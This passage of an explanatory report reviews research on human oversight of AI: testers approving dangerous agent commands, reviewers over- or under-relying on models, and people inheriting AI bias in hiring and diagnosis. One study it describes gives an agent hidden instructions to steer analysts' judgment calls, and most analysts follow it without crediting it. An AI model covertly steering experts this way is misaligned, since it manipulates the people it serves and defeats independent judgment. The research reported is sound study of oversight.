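The decline over the session looks like fatigue, but an alert tester might also have stopped reading. Suppose a tester starts by treating every possible rate of dangerous commands as equally likely. After *n* safe prompts in a row, the chance that the next one is dangerous is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 14% after five safe prompts and 2% after 50. Under the rule that weighs the effort of a check against its expected benefit, reading the 51st prompt is worth about a seventh as much as reading the sixth.

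The catch rate could also fall without anyone becoming less attentive. People who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have included more of them. Placing the dangerous command at a random point in the session would not necessarily remove this problem, because slow readers might never reach the later points.

Anthropic published these figures when it announced that an automated check would replace most of the prompts, so a low catch rate helped its case. The announcement doesn't give the testers' false override rate. A few of the 143 catches may have been luck, since users of the real product reject about 3% of such prompts. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, most testers approved a command they should have stopped.

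### Analysts whose agent took a side

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, but much expert work involves choices with more than one reasonable answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still makes the important decisions.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts. The analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the members had signed up for it, and the board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%. The data did not settle how to calculate the gain, so each analyst had four choices to make:

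- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs
- whether to compare how farms changed after enrolling, or to compare enrolled farms with the others after adjusting for their differences
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership
- whether to count all farms equally or give more weight to those that produce more

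The analyst then recommended what to do with the service. For each choice and for the recommendation, a coin flip that the analyst did not know about decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four choices, analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which side the agent favoured, so they would have agreed with it half the time even if they had ignored it. When the agent favoured the first option, about 86% of analysts chose it, and when it favoured the second, about 14% still chose the first. The agent's support therefore raised the share choosing an option by 72 percentage points. If nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, the agent's leaning determined about 72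 of every 100 choices.

Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent argued against them, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study. That was 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed with them. On 77% of the choices, however, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

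The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. The agent's leaning on whether to expand or stop the service shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 points, with a *p*-value of 0.069. If the leaning had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the result misses the conventional 5% threshold. The gap could be due to chance, but a trial with only 50 people could also easily miss a real effect of this size.

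The agent could also affect the recommendation through the four earlier choices. Each could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, as the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) explains, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%. Using the randomly assigned leanings alone, Herdağdelen and his co-authors could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, so it carries less weight than the planned estimates, though they registered those plans only after the first 17 analysts had started.

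### Influence without an error

An analyst who followed the agent's suggestion to measure yield per hectare made no mistake. Both options were defensible, so this was not over-reliance. The case does not fit in the table of right and wrong outputs, and there is no catch rate to calculate. A second analyst checking the work for errors would have found nothing to correct. Yet whether farmers kept the service could depend on the coin flip that decided which measure the agent suggested.

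Whether that is a problem depends on what the board wants from its analysts. If two methods look equally good, an analyst can reasonably take the agent's suggestion. But suppose the board hires two analysts to get independent opinions, and both use the same agent. If each analyst tossed a coin for each of the four choices, they would match on all four about 6% of the time. If each instead followed the agent's leaning 86% of the time, they would match on all four about 33% of the time. The board might take their agreement as confirmation when much of it came from the agent.

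Models have leanings of their own. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. Such an agent may argue for its choices less firmly than one told to take a side, so the 86% figure could be too high for ordinary use. The analysts were also new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in data analysis. More experienced analysts were not reliably harder to influence, but 50 people are too few to say much about that.

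The researchers then asked the analysts to justify their choices. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, takes this as a sign that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

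This finding is a good reason not to treat a written justification as a record of who made the decision. It is weaker evidence that the analysts were unaware of the influence, because someone asked to defend a statistical method will usually explain why the method is good and may not think to say where they heard about it. Herdağdelen and his co-authors leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

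Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI, and they did much worse. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, 55% of their analyses (about six of 11) had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6% (about three of 50) of those done with AI. They also took longer, a median of 90 minutes against 65. Because the analysts chose whether to use AI, the two groups may have differed in skill to begin with. But the gap is large, and banning the agent to protect the analysts' independence could have led to worse analyses.

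### How the experiments differ from real work

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a machine in ordinary use would make:

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 12 events in 100 | People with no aid |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 suggestions in 40, after ten correct ones | Correct suggestions |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 cases in 6 | Correct recommendations |
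| Anthropic's testers | One dangerous command per session | None without the prompt |

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so reviewers at work may have lower catch rates than the people in these experiments. The testers came closest to this situation and had the lowest catch rate.

The errors in these experiments may also be unusual. Real machines often fail on difficult cases, where a person working alone might also fail. An experimenter can attach a wrong answer to an easy case that most people would have got right without help, so the wrong advice can lower their accuracy more than it usually would.

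Participants in these experiments could not hurt a real patient or crash a real aircraft, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so higher stakes might make people check more. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, tested this by putting money at stake, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers chose difficult questions that the AI answered wrongly, and participants could always decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They answered more questions than people without it but were correct only about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled.

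When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. Experiments without such incentives therefore probably exaggerate over-reliance somewhat, but a reward in an online experiment is very different from responsibility for a patient.

All of these experiments were also short. The students flew for a little over an hour, the physicians had 75 minutes, and most of the analysts finished in about an hour. Reviewers at work may use the same machine for years, and they could learn which cases it gets wrong if somebody tells them about the errors they missed. Without that feedback, approving a wrong output feels the same as approving a correct one, and reviewers may become more confident in the machine each time.

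## Pooled experiments: whether a reviewer improves on the machine

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show how much harm a wrong output can do, but not whether reviewers help overall, which also depends on how often the machine is right and how often reviewers reject its correct outputs. Hundreds of other experiments have measured the overall result. A meta-analysis combines such experiments into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

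The experiments score people in different ways, so a meta-analysis first puts the results on a common scale, usually Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. If officials using a model get 75 files in 100 right on average, officials without it get 70, and the standard deviation is 10 files, *g* is about 0.5. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative *g* means the first group did worse.

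### People, machines and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is roughly what a reviewer does.

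People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). To beat the better of the two, the combination must improve on both the person alone and the AI alone, and on average it improved only on the person.

This average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both the people and the AI when the people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). An organisation that buys a system because it outperforms the staff, and then asks the same staff to review it, is in the second situation.

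One set of experiments in the review used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation. If the people and the AI made errors independently, exactly one of them was right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of those cases, but they would have been right in 69% of them if they had always sided with the AI. On the same assumption, people classifying birds must have chosen the right answer in about 86% of such cases, far more often than if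 they had always trusted the AI or always trusted themselves.

### The 2026 update

The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. The agents search for papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the results as of 26 October 2026. The meta-analysis covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, so it shares almost no studies with the earlier review.

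| Comparison | Effects | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The pattern is the same as before. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the two confidence intervals overlap considerably, and the shortfall shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

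One clinical experiment, by Goh and colleagues, illustrates such a shortfall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians had a median diagnostic score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, the features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects:

- AI improved people's performance more when it was better than they were, which happened mainly in tasks where they had to choose among fixed options.
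- Combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.
- People gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answer. The 2024 review had found no such effect.
- Workers from online crowdsourcing sites gained less than other participants.

These findings are weak grounds for designing a review process. The researchers tested each feature separately, did not correct for the number of tests, and call the results exploratory. The finding on explanations is also ambiguous. When the AI is better than the person, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their scores, even if they catch no more of its errors.

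The results also vary widely. The statistic *I*² estimates the share of variation between results that is not due to chance in who took part. For the comparison with the better partner, it was 97.7% in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026. The average is therefore a poor prediction for any particular office.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update measured the AI alone. The other 397 can show that a tool helps people, but not that people using the tool do better than the tool alone.

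The automated method seems to have worked reasonably well. A second AI agent, using a different company's model, agreed with 90% of a sample of screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes taken from 30 papers. But the researchers' own checks were small. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, so the 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

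### Rejecting a machine that is right

Over-reliance alone can't explain why people working with a more accurate AI do worse than the AI alone, because a reviewer who approved every output would match the AI exactly. In tasks with two possible answers, reviewers who do worse than the AI must be overriding more correct outputs than wrong ones.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied one reason people reject good advice. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done. Before the main task, some saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

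In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was more accurate than the human forecasters. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

This was an all-or-nothing choice made in advance, whereas a reviewer judges one output at a time. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Being able to override a machine may therefore make reviewers more willing to accept it, whether or not they override it well.

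In other experiments, people preferred advice from machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to estimate quantities in a picture or forecast the popularity of songs. Across six experiments, lay people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

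The two findings are compatible, because people may prefer an algorithm to a stranger but not to themselves, and may like it less after seeing it fail. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another explanation, from Castel and colleagues, that people may accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves. The two explanations conflict for a benefits official. She weighs the machine against her own judgement, which suggests she will resist it, but she is deciding for somebody else, which suggests she will accept it more readily.

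### Radiologists who made both errors

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) measured how much weight professionals give to a machine. In the study, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and sometimes with both or neither. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

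The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never received, did improve it. An ideal combination of the AI's and the radiologists' estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so improvement was possible.

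The researchers then estimated how radiologists combined the two sources. The odds of a disease are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. In logarithms, the model that fitted best was roughly:

log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × (own log-odds) + 0.26 × (strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's estimate is when the disease is present than when it is absent. If the two sources were independent, the correct weight for each would be 1.

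Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, and the AI gives an estimate that is 16 times as likely in patients who have the disease as in those who don't. If she can't see what the AI detected, she should move from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 4 to 1, a chance of 80%. With the weights in the study, she would raise her estimate only to about 38%.

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on another patient's lung and, taking it into account, puts the chance of disease at 45%. The AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, and is again 16 times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. It adds no new information, so she should stay at 45%, but with these weights she goes up to about 63%.

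If she orders more tests whenever the chance is above 50%, she wrongly skips them for the first patient and wrongly orders them for the second. She under-relies on the AI in one case and over-relies on it in the other, even though she gives it the same weight in both. The radiologists who followed wrong mammogram grades in the earlier experiment may therefore not have been unusually trusting.

The estimates also explain why the average did not change. AI assistance helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis. The weights also varied between radiologists, about 48% of whom improved with the AI. Still, a model in which radiologists' only error was giving the AI too little weight could not reproduce the harm.

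Telling such a reviewer to trust the machine more, or less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. For example, if a reviewer who is 85% accurate overrode a 95%-accurate machine in a random half of their 1,850 disagreements, she would accept about 212 errors she could have caught and reject about 712 correct outputs. She needs to know when to override it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate.

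### Recruiters with a better machine

Reviewers have less reason to check a machine as it improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether they check less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a software job and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

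One group of recruiters got recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and a second group's AI was right about 75% of the time. A third group got perfect recommendations, and a fourth got none. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AI was, let them practise with it and paid them a bonus for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, as the checking rule predicts. Dell'Acqua also reports that the group with the 75% AI made better decisions, and concludes that firms may sometimes do better with a worse AI.

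The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The difference was statistically significant only on a 10-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the plain accuracy of their decisions from the published regressions:

| Recommendations | AI alone | Recruiters' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% |
| From the weaker AI | about 75% | 75.4% |
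| From the better AI | about 85% | 74.4% |

On this measure, the recruiters with the better AI scored almost 11 points below the AI alone. For every 100 applications, they must have overridden at least 10 or 11 correct recommendations. As Collins points out, they would have made far better decisions if they had accepted every recommendation, though people often cite the experiment as a warning about blind trust.

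Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that a person who makes an effort is always right. On that assumption, a better machine can do harm by discouraging effort. But the recruiters without AI, who had to rely on their own effort, were right only 72% of the time. The theory would fit a reviewer who can phone a claimant's employer better than it fits a recruiter guessing at mathematical ability from a CV.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the *p*-value was only just below 0.05. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions said that one AI had performed "very well" and the other "well", so the recruiters may have reacted to the praise. Collins is more confident in the finding that they spent less time with the better AI.

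### What the averages leave out

Most of these studies report only the combined accuracy of the person and the machine. Like the approval rate, this figure doesn't show the catch rate, because a reviewer who approves everything gets the same score as one who catches 50 errors and introduces 50 new ones.

Joint accuracy also counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that in fields such as radiology and bail decisions, keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

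Suppose a machine makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. Ten of them cost £100,000 each and the rest cost £500 each. A reviewer catches six of the costly errors and 24 of the others, but also turns 80 correct outputs into £500 errors. The number of errors rises from 200 to 250, so a meta-analysis would record worse performance with the reviewer. Yet the total cost falls from about £1.1 million to about £520,000.

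The pooled experiments can't show whether real reviewers catch rare, serious errors. If 100 people each judge 40 cases and a serious error occurs once in 1,000 cases, the experiment contains about four serious errors, too few to estimate a catch rate.

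## Experiments with discriminatory systems: whether reviewers remove inherited bias

Average accuracy doesn't show whom the remaining errors harm, so a reviewer can improve it and still leave one group worse off than another. Organisations want reviewers partly to prevent this. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. If a model has inherited a bias from past decisions or a poor label, a recruiter should in theory notice that it passes over good candidates from one group and reinstate them.

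### Choosing between equal candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people online in the United States and asked them to choose whom to interview for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each person saw four sets of five applicants and had four minutes to pick three from each set. Two of the five were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, which helped to hide the study's purpose. Names and memberships, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled race.

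The first set came without advice. For the other three, a simulated AI recommended candidates evenly across races, with a moderate bias or with a severe one. The researchers based the moderate bias on how strongly three real language models preferred white candidates, and reversed its direction for some participants. With the severe bias, the simulated AI recommended candidates of only one race.

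Anyone who picked three of the four qualified applicants had to choose either two white candidates or two from the other group. For high-status jobs, the results were:

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Even | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
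| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Low-status jobs showed a similar pattern. The 90% is a share of sets, not of candidates. It means that a white candidate got an interview about 95% of the time and an equally qualified non-white candidate about 55% of the time. Without any preference, both figures would be 75%.

The participants chose almost evenly when they worked alone, so the bias came from the AI. But, as with the analysts' choice of methods, accepting the advice didn't make their choices any worse, so the experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a better candidate because an AI advised it.

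The researchers also did not ask participants to look for bias, telling them instead that the study was about whether the AI's choices resembled people's and whether it saved time. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" such bias, but the experiment shows only that these participants did not. Some were also not paying much attention. Participants chose the unqualified applicant in 15% of the sets, and the researchers discarded those answers.

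Having a low opinion of the advice did not reliably protect people from its bias. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found that severe bias against white candidates still made people who rated the advice as poor about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of white candidates for high-status jobs.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious links between race and status. They were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, and the University of Washington suggests that companies could include such tests in training. The evidence is weak because none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The change also depended on the status of the job, not on what the AI recommended, so it doesn't show that the test made anyone better at resisting biased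 recommendations.

### What twenty files can show

Each participant saw only one set with moderately biased advice, which is far too little to reveal a pattern. A recruiter who reads files all day has more evidence, but usually still not enough.

Suppose a system passes 40% of applicants from group A and 25% from group B, although the two groups are equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the conventional 5% level, the number of cases needed from each group is about

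(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149.

The standard error is how much the measured gap typically varies by chance. A gap counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the extra 0.84 ensures that four samples in five reach that threshold. The middle term reflects how much the results vary from case to case. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small gap requires far more cases. If the system passed 35% of group B, the comparison would require about 1,470 cases per group.

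A reviewer who sees twenty files, ten from each group, can expect the system to pass four from group A and two or three from group B. In about 31% of such batches, group B would do at least as well as group A. A standard statistical test (Fisher's exact test) would detect the gap in less than 4% of batches.

Often one group is also much smaller. If one applicant in ten belongs to group B, the comparison takes about 750 files, 75 of them from group B. At twenty files a day, the reviewer would need to remember the results of more than seven weeks of work. A computer could count the results from a log in seconds, but someone would still have to establish that the groups were equally good.

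Reading each file carefully doesn't solve the problem, because the biased rejections may look like ordinary close calls. Of every 100 applicants from group B, the system rejects 75. It would still reject 60 if it treated them like group A, so only 15 of the 75 rejections result from the bias.

### Explanations of a biased diagnosis

A reviewer might not need hundreds of cases if the machine showed how it reached each answer. A single case could reveal that a model bases its diagnosis on the wrong part of an X-ray. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 and described in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

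The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They worked alone on the first two cases and were right 73% of the time. On the next six they saw an AI's predictions, some from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which showed the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

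| Accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

When the model was biased, the explanations pointed to areas that had nothing to do with the patient's condition. The researchers thought this was obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. With explanations, the biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy by about two points less, but the standard model also increased it by one or two points more. There is little sign that the explanations helped clinicians tell the two models apart.

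Unlike the mammogram experiment and the trial of AI-trained physicians, this experiment can separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice, because the clinicians first worked without AI. When the models gave no explanations, the clinicians' results with the two models differed by about 14 points. Roughly 11 of those points were harm from the biased model, and three were the benefit of the standard one. The split is approximate because the unaided cases always came first and the clinicians answered a web survey instead of treating patients.

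Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have. They may not have known how to interpret a highlighted patch of an X-ray. If so, a plain warning that the system discriminates might work better.

### Professionals who knew the system could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment that included such a warning, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Members of the public in Italy and Germany first played the part of applicants. They completed one task representing work, adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and another representing borrowing, in which they received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300 and decided how much to pay back.

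The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. Both used an applicant's age, education, income and score on a short questionnaire that stood in for an interview. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left both out.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with a fair model or with a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate, and that relying on the fair one would not. The screen also showed how the model graded each characteristic. On one example screen, "male" had two plus signs and "female" had two minus signs, so participants could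 see the bias without going through 150 cases.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports first that the professionals followed the two kinds of model equally often. They followed neither very much, so this finding does not suggest automation bias. Even when the model graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. EU Policy Lab's earlier *Fair decision making* (2024) reports that they largely ignored the advice.

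The advice did still affect who was chosen:

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Professionals favoured women | German professionals favoured Germans; Italian professionals favoured neither |
| Fair model | Preference for women disappeared | German professionals still favoured Germans |
| Generic model | Preference turned against women, at least among male professionals | Bias against Italians grew, most of all among Italian professionals |

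The finding on women is the least certain. Gaudeul and colleagues report in their conference paper that the generic model led to discrimination against women overall. Their longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), finds the reversal among male professionals and describes the overall effect as less discrimination against men. The original preference for women was probably small, since advice that people followed so little could hardly have removed a large one.

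The professionals also followed their own preferences. Those who said before the task that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and this link was about as strong with either model as without one. Gender and nationality therefore still influenced decisions when the model excluded them.

### Why they did not object

Even after the warning, the professionals who used the generic model rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair model. How much the professionals said they relied on a model also had no clear relation to how often they followed it. An organisation that surveys its reviewers about bias may therefore learn very little about what they do.

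They had some financial reason to tolerate the generic model. Loans to the applicants it recommended returned about 120 units on average, compared with 115 for the fair model and 110 for the professionals who had the generic model's advice. In hiring, the generic model's candidates completed about 65 sums, compared with 61 for the fair model's candidates, which was also the average for all applicants. In this sample, gender and nationality evidently helped predict performance, so an employer interested only in results would have preferred the discriminatory model.

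The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each, and seven of them later joined group workshops. Participants generally saw their job as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. One said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". The participants were volunteers and mostly Italian, so the interviews suggest why some people accept a discriminatory recommendation but not how common each reason is.

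Those interviewed also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model, and feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well. They thought they could assess an individual case better than an AI, particularly from an interview. The experiment doesn't support this confidence, since professionals working alone did no better than random selection. But they saw only a score and never met the applicants, so the experiment wasn't a fair test of interviewing.

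In a separate workshop, specialists in AI fairness questioned whether deleting gender and nationality makes a model fair. They and the policymakers the researchers consulted wanted organisations to measure the outcomes of people and AI working together, instead of only checking that everyone had followed the rules.

### Failing to see a bias and sharing it

The American participants chose evenly without advice, so those who followed a moderately biased AI probably did not notice its bias. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, cite a similar result by Adam and colleagues. In that experiment, biased advice strongly influenced how people responded to mental health emergencies, although people without the advice showed no bias.

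The German professionals, by contrast, favoured Germans before they saw any model's recommendations. Reviewers who share a system's bias have no wish to correct it, and they may introduce the same bias when they review a fair system's decisions. Others may notice a bias and dislike it but go along with it because they think their employer wants them to.

These reviewers need different remedies. Knowledge4Policy, the Commission's research site, suggests guidance for well-meaning reviewers and restrictions for those who intend to discriminate. Showing a well-meaning reviewer how often the system passes each group could reveal a problem that she can't see from her own files. But if she shares the system's bias, the same figures may reassure her that its decisions match her own.

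An organisation can look for a shared bias by comparing how often a reviewer overturns rejections in each group. Take 1,000 equally good applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, with the same pass rates as before. Each of the reviewers below overturns 135 rejections:

| Rejections overturned | Group A passed | Group B passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (machine alone) | 400 | 250 | 150 |
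| 10% in both groups | 460 | 325 | 135 |
| 15% in group A, 6% in group B | 490 | 295 | 195 |
| None in group A, 18% in group B | 400 | 385 | 15 |

The total number of overrides doesn't show which reviewer almost closes the gap and which one widens it. Perhaps more surprisingly, the even-handed reviewer treats both groups alike and leaves nine-tenths of the gap in place. To remove it, she would have to overturn a larger share of group B's rejections, and she has no reason to do that unless she knows the system is biased. It would usually be easier to correct the system.

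Wilson and colleagues note that earlier findings conflict on whether people amplify or reduce a machine's bias. Differences between reviewers could explain part of this conflict, because the same advice can introduce a bias in one person and offset an existing bias in another.

### Errors that outlast the machine

An organisation that discovers a bias can switch the system off, but the people who used it may keep making the same errors. Vicente and Matute asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest the rule was reversed. A simulated AI gave correct advice on every type of sample except one, on which it was always wrong. This error was systematic, but it was not a bias against a social group.

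In the second of their three experiments, 199 people classified 60 samples with or without the AI, and then everyone classified 25 more without it. In the third, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without. Some used the AI first and others used it second. The table gives the error rates on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| | Began with the AI | Began without it |
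|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, first part | 35% (AI on) | 6% (AI off) |
| Second experiment, second part | 18% (AI off) | 5% (AI off) |
| Third experiment, first part | 37% (AI on) | 7% (AI off) |
| Third experiment, second part | 33% (AI off) | 37% (AI on) |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake after it was removed. They also tended to show the same bias on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Practising alone first did not protect people, who made few errors unaided but many once the AI began to advise them.

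In the second experiment, 58% of the people with the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, and in the third, about 81% of participants did. The rule for classifying samples was simple and participants had practised it, so they could have checked any answer by looking at the picture.

Vicente and Matute call this an influence "in the long term", which overstates the result because the second part followed the first in the same session. The researchers consider that participants may have learned the AI's error, or may just have needed time to start looking carefully again. Days or weeks of ordinary work without the AI might remove the effect.

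If reviewers keep a system's bias after they stop using the system, independent review would be weaker. A benefits official who no longer sees a risk score may still judge claims partly from habits she learned by using it, so someone who has never used the score would be a better check.

A follow-up study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), tested whether warnings help. People told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its errors and pick up its bias than people told it was right 80% of the time. A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced the bias people picked up, but those who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than those who worked without the AI.

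Bias can also grow when people and machines learn from each other. Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. This happened across several kinds of judgement and several algorithms, including a widely used text-to-image system.

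In an office, the loop could run through the training data. If a model exaggerates a bias in past decisions and new officials pick up the exaggerated bias, the next model could be trained on more biased decisions than the last, even if every official was trying to be fair. An organisation could interrupt this by having people who have never seen the model's output decide some of the training cases, although their decisions might still contain the original bias.

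## Records and surveys of reviewers at work

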